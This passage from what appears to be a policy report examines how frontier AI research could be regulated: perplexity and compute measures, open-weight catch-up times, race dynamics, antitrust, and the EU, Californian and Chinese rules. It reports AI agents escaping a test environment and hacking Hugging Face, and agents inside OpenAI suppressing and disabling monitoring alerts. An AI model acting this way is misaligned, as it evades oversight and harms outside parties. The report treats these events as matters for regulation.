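The most serious objection to a perplexity limit is that perplexity measures only pretraining. The blogger thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5.2 scores about 28 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so a perplexity limit would have missed most of the progress in those years. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, during the same period, so some real improvement in prediction may not show in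 the graph. But Pachocki concedes that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. A company that reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through more post-training.

Different tokenizers also make scores hard to compare between companies. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200 nats. If one model's tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.8 and 1.0. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte, which converts the total loss to bits and divides it by the passage's length in bytes. Both models would then score about 0.29.

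Bits-per-byte scores still depend on how closely a model's training data matches the test text. A model trained on a lot of computer code will predict code better than one trained mostly on novels, even if the other is more capable overall. A shared test would need text that no company had trained on, and OpenAI's internal code can't easily serve the whole industry. Microsoft was able to report a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer.

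Even perfectly comparable perplexity scores would not show where to set the limit. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki expects smaller improvements to bring larger leaps in ability as perplexity nears its unknown minimum. For now, perplexity is more useful as a published indicator of how fast pretraining is improving, which only requires each company to measure its own successive models in the same way. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called on other companies to follow.

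### What remains out of reach

None of these measures gives a regulator much control over algorithmic ideas. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 the volunteers have cut the training time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work. No compute threshold or spending rule would apply to these volunteers. A rule could try to prohibit particular algorithms, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that describing the dangerous ones in law might reveal them to foreign adversaries.

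Still, a technique that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and someone has to pay to test it at that scale. OpenAI lists computing power among the limits on its own research and expects this limit to matter more as AI removes others. A chip shortage would therefore slow the use of many ideas that no regulator could suppress.

Small experiments inside AI companies add up to a lot of computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for major training runs or serving customers. A threshold that counts only each model's final training run would miss these experiments. A rule based on a company's total computing or spending would include them, but would not show which ones mattered.

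Internal use is even harder to see from outside, because a company can run copies of an unreleased model on the same chips that serve its customers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic publicly estimated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7, while METR calculated 1.9 because it included unreleased models. METR's investigation at Anthropic required access to training data, computing records and staff. A law could require companies to give regulators such access. Without it, a regulator would have only public information, which would always be out of date.

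### How long a control can hold

Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download, so people can run them privately, adapt them and use them for safety research. Hugging Face used one to help defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. But the developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies, and users can often remove the safeguards. Restricting access to a dangerous ability therefore works only until an open-weight model has it too.

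How long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones depends on the ability and the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. Epoch AI has published similar comparisons for general ability and, on 16 October 2026, for hacking.

| Comparison | Period | Lag of open-weight models |
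|---|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber, AISI | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Cyber, AISI | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The latest estimate of how far open models lag in hacking, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The estimated lag is slightly longer than most of AISI's range from a few months earlier, but the two groups use different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap is widening. The lag may be longer than it appears on public benchmarks, which *How far behind are open models* found understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. At that ratio, four months would become nearly eight.

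If a developer releases a model with a dangerous hacking ability only to vetted customers, then by the October estimate anyone could download a model with comparable ability about half a year later. AISI regards this period as time for defenders to prepare, but some will need longer. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

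Half a year is also much shorter than most legislatures need to pass a law. The EU took three years to pass the AI Act after first drafting it. If it waited for a dangerous ability to appear before drafting a restriction on access, open-weight models would probably have the ability long before the restriction took effect. Legislators would have to pass the restriction beforehand, with a trigger that needs no new legislation, or extend it to the release of open-weight models.

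The lag between closed and open-weight models is measured from the closed model's release, so withholding a model can delay open-weight developers for longer. They can't distil a model they can't use, though they may discover the same methods independently. A halt that applied only to the leading companies would achieve less than it seems, because open-weight developers could catch up within months if they kept their present pace. They might slow down without new frontier models to learn from, but nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on those models.

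These limits matter most for rules against misuse. Requiring companies to isolate their tests or monitor their internal agents remains useful after an older ability becomes public, because those companies still hold the strongest unreleased models, which might cause accidents there.

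## Which political, legal and commercial obstacles stand in the way?

A regulator could have a sound measure of dangerous research and still be unable to use it, because companies resist, courts object or the next president repeals the rule. Better knowledge of the risks would remove some of these obstacles. Others would remain even if the risks were fully understood, so a government that waited for the science to settle would still face them.

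### Why a company that wants a rule won't slow down alone

Suppose companies A and B are developing the same kind of AI, and the business is worth 10 units. If they work at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one slows down, it gets 2 and its rival gets 8. An accident would cost each company 10, whichever of them caused it. The chance of an accident is zero if both slow down, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. These invented numbers give the following payoffs after subtracting the expected loss, with A's first.

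| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 5 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In this situation, a company can sincerely support a common rule and still refuse to slow down without one. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for both.

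In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). In August, Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to their almost weekly releases (Broadband Breakfast, *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026).

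Better knowledge could end the race in some cases. If the companies learned that an accident would cost each of them more than 15, rather than 10, each would do better to slow down whatever its rival did. But each company counts only its own losses. Once an accident is bad enough to bankrupt a company, its owners lose no more money if the damage is ten times as great. The public bears the rest, so a company could understand the risk perfectly and still race.

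The table exaggerates the problem by treating the race as a single choice. Companies choose again every few months, and each can match a rival's restraint if it can observe it. Restraint is hard to observe when so much research happens on unreleased models inside the company, so competitors have their own reason to want outside inspectors.

### China as an argument

The same table could describe the United States and China, except that no authority above them can impose the penalty. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said competition with China is the argument he hears against safety rules. This argument is strong against a long halt, since Chinese developers of open-weight models are only months behind. It is much weaker against a duty to report incidents within seven days, which need not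 delay a training run.

The US government's conduct also weakens the argument that the race with China is too close for safety rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 AI chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of the main chip involved. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Still, a government that considers the race that close has an even better reason not to sell China the hardware.

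Others use the rivalry to argue for slowing down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. A longer lead would let American companies spend more time on safety without falling behind. The state newspaper China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". China has little reason to join an agreement meant to keep it behind, though the American and Chinese governments agreed that month to hold talks on AI.

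### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

American companies could try to escape the dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products looks much like a cartel's agreement to limit output. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because cheap work might endanger the public. The court rejected this defence and ruled that competitors can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

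On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to coordinate the pace of development. He wanted the US government to mediate their talks or at least allow them, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day.

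Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. According to Huamani, they don't object to each company slowing down on its own. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of a binding agreement, but the suit shows that even discussing such an agreement carries a legal risk.

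Antitrust officials have mostly replied that companies don't need a waiver to cooperate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement by the FTC and the Justice Department that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. By analogy, AI developers could share incident reports, model weaknesses and defenses. Talks about release dates, spending on training or the pace of research are much riskier. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

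The disagreement is partly about whether the companies want only to talk or also to slow down together. An antitrust waiver for conversations wouldn't clearly protect an agreement to slow down, which is the part most likely to be illegal. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The Justice Department has reportedly considered new guidance instead on when it might sue companies, but this wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing for triple damages.

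A law would avoid most of this antitrust trouble. Companies that obey a speed limit set by Congress aren't conspiring, and courts have long let competitors lobby together for a law, even one that reduces competition. Antitrust is therefore a serious obstacle to self-regulation but only a small one to regulation by law. Better evidence about AI risk wouldn't remove the obstacle to self-regulation, because the engineers lost on the kind of defence they offered, regardless of how dangerous cheap work might have been.

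### Who supplies the facts

Companies that lobby for a law may shape it to suit themselves. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Officials depend on developers for facts about their models, so capture can happen without bribery. Developers can leave facts out. They can also send so much technical material that officials and other groups can't keep up, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture.

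Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in public comments to US agencies. Before an agency issues a rule, it usually publishes a proposal and invites anyone to respond. The researchers chose 40 proposals and requests for information on AI that had led to some government response. They removed very short comments and near-copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source the comments cited, and checked its accuracy on comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared groups of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

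Business comments cited less evidence than comments from every other group except individuals, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with evidence.

| Commenter | Citations per comment of equal length, relative to business |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times |
| Trade associations | 1.7 times |
| Individuals | 0.6 times |

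Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Of the 38 commenters that made more than half of all self-citations by organisations, only 10 were businesses. But 64% of businesses' self-citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities.

Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little sign of information capture. That conclusion is sound for citations, but the facts that matter most for AI research are often not in any citable document. If a developer tells an agency what its unreleased models did in an internal test, the comment might cite nothing and still be the agency's only source on the subject. The study also couldn't measure whether the comments changed any rules, and companies can influence officials through lobbying,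 testimony and the press.

Ferguson suspects the companies of wanting regulation for their own benefit. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington. He argues that established companies can absorb the cost of complying with new rules, while the same cost keeps newcomers out. If the established companies could also legally coordinate, nobody would be left to compete with them. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded the smaller AI company Cohere, also objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules under an antitrust waiver.

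This is a good objection to a licence that every developer must buy before starting work, but it is weak against a rule based on a company's research spending, because new companies wouldn't have to comply until they were already very large.

Better knowledge of the risks would reduce regulatory capture more directly than any other obstacle, provided that knowledge came from outside the companies. An agency that could check developers' claims itself would have less reason to defer to them.

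### Testing bodies without the power to test

The United States and Britain created their testing bodies partly to acquire that knowledge. The American one began as the AI Safety Institute and, after two name changes, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm WilmerHale expects Congress to ask how recent changes in CAISSI's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026).

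Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024. In October 2026, the heavier users at OpenAI each used about $23,000 worth of AI agents a day at list prices. Two researchers working at that rate would use more than $10 million worth in a working year.

Britain started its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with £100 million, but no British law obliges a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so the institute can test one only if the developer agrees. A developer that disliked the results could cooperate less next time.

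Ferguson told lawmakers in 2025 that by the time heavy-handed regulators "even figure out what's going on, it will have changed", according to The Record's *FTC’s Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won’t regulate AI until after problems occur*. He meant this as a reason to wait for problems, but it is equally a reason to hire people who can work out what is going on sooner. Outside evaluators such as METR can supply some of the expertise, though they too have depended on the companies' permission for access. Legislators could fix the access problem quickly, but building a staff able to interpret models and records takes years. A government that waits for the risks to become clear will have to start building that staff from nothing at that point.

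### Code, model parameters and free speech

American courts could strike down some rules under the First Amendment, especially rules on publication. Judges have treated source code as speech since the encryption cases, among them the *Bernstein* ruling that an appeals court later withdrew, but the government can still restrict it in some circumstances. Courts are strictest with rules that require permission before publication or target what a text expresses, and they allow more when a rule targets what a program does. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order concerned the program's function.

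A model's parameters are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because people can read code, but nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. But researchers publish parameters to share their results, and the finished model produces text. It is uncertain how courts would weigh these points. They would be most likely to strike down a rule that forbade papers describing a training method, or one that let officials refuse permission without clear standards. They would be more likely to uphold a narrow ban that left papers alone and covered only the release of parameters for models that had failed a specified test of dangerous ability.

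Ignorance of the risks matters more in free-speech cases than in antitrust, because the government has to justify a restriction on speech with evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies showed at best a correlation with aggression, and the court held that the state had to bear the risk of that uncertainty. But in January 2025 the court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market, giving considerable weight to the government's predictions about national security. Lawyers defending a limit on dangerous parameters would want the judge to follow the TikTok decision rather than the video game one.

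Disclosure rules can also raise free-speech problems, because they compel companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that part of a California law was probably unconstitutional because it made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A duty to report facts, such as a break-in or the size of a training run, would be easier to defend than a duty to publish the company's opinion on whether its research could end in catastrophe.

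### States against Congress

The states have passed the main American laws on frontier AI, but Congress can override them through federal preemption. A federal rule may set a minimum that states can exceed, or it may stop states from making their own rules. In 2025 a House committee took up a budget bill that would have banned state regulation of AI models for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a later version of the ban. That December, President Trump issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

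In July 2026, the FTC argued in a proposed policy that federal rules could override conflicting state requirements, and it singled out Colorado's AI law, according to Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’*. The proposal was about chatbots' responses to users, so it had little to do with research.

The Great American AI Act, a draft that two members of the House released in June 2026, dealt with research directly. For three years, unless Congress renewed the clause, it would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use AI. The office of Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the draft, said the clause would displace California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. The matters covered by the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been left to the federal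 government.

There is a reasonable case for such a clause. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so it can't follow one set of training rules in California and another in Texas. In practice, the strictest state's rules would apply nationwide. The time limit also gives Congress a deadline for reconsidering the clause.

But three years is a long time in this field. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about a thousandfold before the clause expired. States couldn't correct a weak federal law in the meantime. A similar clause would have stopped Cambridge, Massachusetts, from extending the gene-splicing rules to private companies in the 1970s.

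The clause has become less likely to pass since the midterm elections. WilmerHale considers broad preemption unlikely, partly because the senator in line to chair the commerce committee opposes it and 26 attorneys general from both parties have asked Congress to prohibit it. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is reworking a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws that are weaker than the bill. Understanding the risks better wouldn't end this dispute, because people who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether the federal government or the states should deal with it.

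### What one president can undo

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He also withdrew a 2021 memorandum that day that had committed federal agencies to basing decisions on the best available evidence.

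Early restriction was attractive in the worked example because an executive order is easy to lift if it proves needless, but a president can just as easily lift one that is still needed. Agency rules may also become less stable. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will, as Legal 500's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (2026) explains. An agency that can revise a safety threshold as evidence arrives could face pressure to revise it for other reasons.

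Trump has refused to slow AI development and has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". In late September he invited AI executives to the White House to announce a voluntary accord. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called the accord "laughably toothless" in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). She would use existing laws, including those against hacking, deceptive business practices and defective products. Prosecutors could do this without a vote in Congress, but only if they were willing to bring cases. Hacking laws also usually require intent, which would be hard to prove if a badly set up test led a model to break into another company's systems.

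In November the Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. They would still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

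Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants much stricter rules, thinks 60 Senate votes are probably within reach, but not enough votes to override a veto. He suggests attaching measures to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill, and would start with proper funding for CAISI. Congress can also make company staff testify under oath, which needs no presidential signature and might reveal what companies have not disclosed voluntarily.

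Public opinion favours regulation. Wiblin cites polls, without naming the pollsters, in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development, and 67% think AI is advancing too quickly. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

These answers show more about AI in general than about research. Candidates campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Congress could pass several popular laws in response to those complaints without regulating research.

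More research may not change President Trump's mind. Wiblin thinks it would probably take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in to persuade him or produce a majority that could override him. Wiblin wants people to draft good legislation now, because after such an event the public may be furious and many of the legislators will know little about the subject.

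## What do the first rules require, and have they changed what developers do?

The EU, California and China already have rules in force for AI developers, New York's take effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a law that requires audits from 2028. Most of the duties apply when a company releases a model. California's law regulates work inside the laboratory more than the others do, but mostly by requiring companies to describe that work.

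### Europe's exemption for research

The EU's AI Act exempts most research. Article 2 excludes models developed solely for scientific research, as well as any research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market, whether by a company or a university. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. A model that breaks out of a simulated test and attacks a real company would not obviously count as such a trial.

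A developer that plans to sell a large model in Europe has some duties before the sale. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the computation threshold for systemic risk, and it can learn this before training ends. Providers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the parameters from theft. Article 55 lists development as a possible source of systemic risks, alongside sale and use.

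The Act is less clear about internal use. According to its recitals, the duties don't apply to a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An unreleased model that helps design its successor might fit that description. A regulator could reply that the successor is a product and the work is therefore essential to it, but the text doesn't settle the point.

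A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or by some other means. Signatories write a safety framework, run lighter evaluations at chosen points during development, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before its release. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. Most of the large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

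The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. Four months is too short to judge the effect of these powers. An investigation would normally begin with requests for information, which the Commission doesn't have to publish, so a lack of public cases is weak evidence of how companies are behaving.

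### What California asks about work inside the company

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. The risk can come from developing, storing, using or releasing the model.

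Each large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", how it secures unreleased parameters, and how it handles the danger that a model inside the company will get around oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, though it may choose another "reasonable" schedule.

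| Duty | Covers work before release? | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | The public, with redactions |
| Report on a new model | No, it is due at release | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Yes | State staff with a specific need to know |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Yes | State officials, who may pass it on; the public gets anonymized totals |
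| Employee's warning | Yes | The Attorney General, among others; the public gets anonymized totals |

The summaries of internal risk come closest to regulating research, but they are the most secret. The state's annual reports must cover incidents and employees' warnings, but not these summaries. The law lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature and the governor, but has no similar provision for the summaries. There are reasonable grounds for secrecy, since a description of how a model might escape its monitors could help a thief or a competitor. But the summaries were partly meant to inform legislators, who may learn nothing from them about whether internal use is getting more dangerous.

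Incident reports have a different weakness, which is that developers have to report the theft of a model's parameters, or the loss of control of a model, only if somebody dies or is injured. They also have to report catastrophes. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the developer has to report it only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. News coverage has described the rule both more broadly and more narrowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) gave cyberattacks as an example of a reportable incident, while CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) left out the clause on deception.

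That clause is the only one that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in, in which nobody was hurt. A lawyer would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI itself, that the hacking test was not designed to provoke the deception, and that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely. Each point is arguable. A second case looks like a closer match. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI may have reported this to the state, but the law would keep the report confidential.

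Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and they are capped at $1 million per violation. The maximum European fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million. SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory with little revenue that trains a model above the threshold must still report incidents and publish basic facts about any model it releases, but SB 53 sets no fine for failing to do so.

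### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's text, so it covers internal use in much the same way. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act has not taken effect, so developers' conduct under it can't be measured yet.

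The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together because all three deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits. California's SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to pass an audit. An audit could expose a company that publishes a good framework and ignores it, but the first audits are more than a year away.

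The federal government has preferred voluntary commitments. At the White House on 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Such controls could apply to research before release, but no agency can enforce the accord. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the federal vision behind the meeting as favoring self-regulation over government oversight.

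In June the US government showed that it can act forcefully by imposing export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over national security concerns. The company had to suspend access. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June. Such controls restrict who may use a finished model but don't regulate the experiments and training that produced it.

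### China's two sets of rules

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, exempt research much as Europe's do. They do not apply to an organization that develops a model without offering it to the public. A company that offers a chatbot to the public in mainland China may have to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, which suggests that companies take the requirement seriously, but registration provides little information about their research.

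A second set of rules does apply to research itself. Since December 2023, Chinese universities, institutes and companies whose AI research touches on sensitive ethical questions have had to set up ethics committees. Some projects also need a second review by outside experts before they go ahead. These include projects to develop algorithms that can mobilize public opinion, or highly autonomous decision systems for use where safety or health is at risk.

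This is closer in reach to the gene-splicing guidelines of 1976 than anything in American or European AI law is. It requires review before the work starts, and it applies to companies as well as universities. But the list reflects the Chinese government's concerns, with public opinion near the top, and it omits AI systems that do AI research. Review by a developer's own committee also has the weakness that American biologists found when funding agencies vetted their own projects.

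### What researchers tried on their own

Researchers had been discussing similar boards for years. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed committees that would review AI research for safety, modeled on those that review experiments on people, but no general system followed. Existing American ethics boards can't easily do this job. Under federal rules, they are supposed to protect human subjects, which most training runs don't have, and they are not supposed to consider the possible long-term effects of applying what a study discovers.

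In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce false or abusive material in bulk. It released bigger versions in stages and the full one that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave outsiders nine months to study the smaller versions, but by the end it no longer kept the capability from anyone, because two students had published their own copy in August.

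Conferences can influence more people, but they act late, because reviewers see a paper only after the experiment is over. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences in the field, asked authors to discuss the wider effects of their work, and the next year it made this part of a checklist.

The best-measured case is at Stanford, where applicants for certain AI grants had to describe their project's risks to society, and how they would reduce them, before receiving the money. *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein et al., 2021) reports on the first year, which covered 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These are self-reports with no comparison group, so the true effect could be smaller. The scheme also relied on control of the researchers' funding, and no similar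 body has that control over a company like OpenAI.

### A first year with little to count

SB 53 was supposed to produce evidence about AI risks by having companies disclose what they know and giving the government ways to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the law on this ground. Several of the paper's contributors have since taken jobs with interested parties, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports.

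Almost none of that evidence is public yet. The state's first anonymized report on incidents is not due until after 1 January 2027. Early in 2026, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system, and companies had to use contact details on its website. The law gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it but does not define "discover", so Mondaq advised company lawyers to settle on their own definition. A low count in the first report could therefore reflect few incidents, a narrow definition of "discover" or lawyers' caution about reporting.

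The published frameworks are easier to inspect, but they are poor evidence that the law changed anything, because SB 53's preamble says the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily. The law added a penalty for breaking them, but a breach can be hard to prove, and ambiguous wording favors the company that wrote it. In February, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing a coding model without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework called for. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if the model also had another capability, and that the wording had been ambiguous.

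The law's effect would be hard to isolate even with full access to the records, because SB 53, Europe's code of practice and the break-ins of summer 2026 all affected the same few companies within about a year. Comparing companies above and below the revenue threshold would not be convincing, because there are too few of them and they differ in too many other ways.

### A lawsuit under older laws

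California's biggest action against a frontier developer so far relies on much older law. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law.

The suit is about research before release. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that, before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping, while it assured the public that the tests were strictly controlled.

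The older laws have practical advantages for the state. Neither claim, as press reports describe them, requires 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Associated Press reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky conduct, which could cost the company far more than SB 53's penalties. Part of the complaint might have fallen under SB 53, which forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty would have been only $1 million per violation.

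None of this has been proved in court. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and that it had responded to the incident with published investigations and stronger safeguards. Those measures came before the suit, so the suit did not cause them. Suing after the event also creates uncertainty that SB 53 was designed to avoid. A company can read a statute in advance, but it may learn what "nuisance" means for an AI experiment only when a judge decides, possibly years later. A cautious company might then avoid useful safety tests along with reckless ones.

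The suit does weaken one argument for waiting, that the law can't be applied to AI research until legislators understand the research well enough to write special rules. It also weakens one argument for special rules, because California apparently didn't need any to bring its case. The court hasn't ruled yet, so it isn't known whether the state can win without them.

### Promises that nobody enforces

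There is more data on voluntary pledges, because outsiders can compare what companies promised with what they published. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models, share information about risks and protect model parameters. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) grades each company on its public disclosures, using a detailed scoring sheet based on these commitments.

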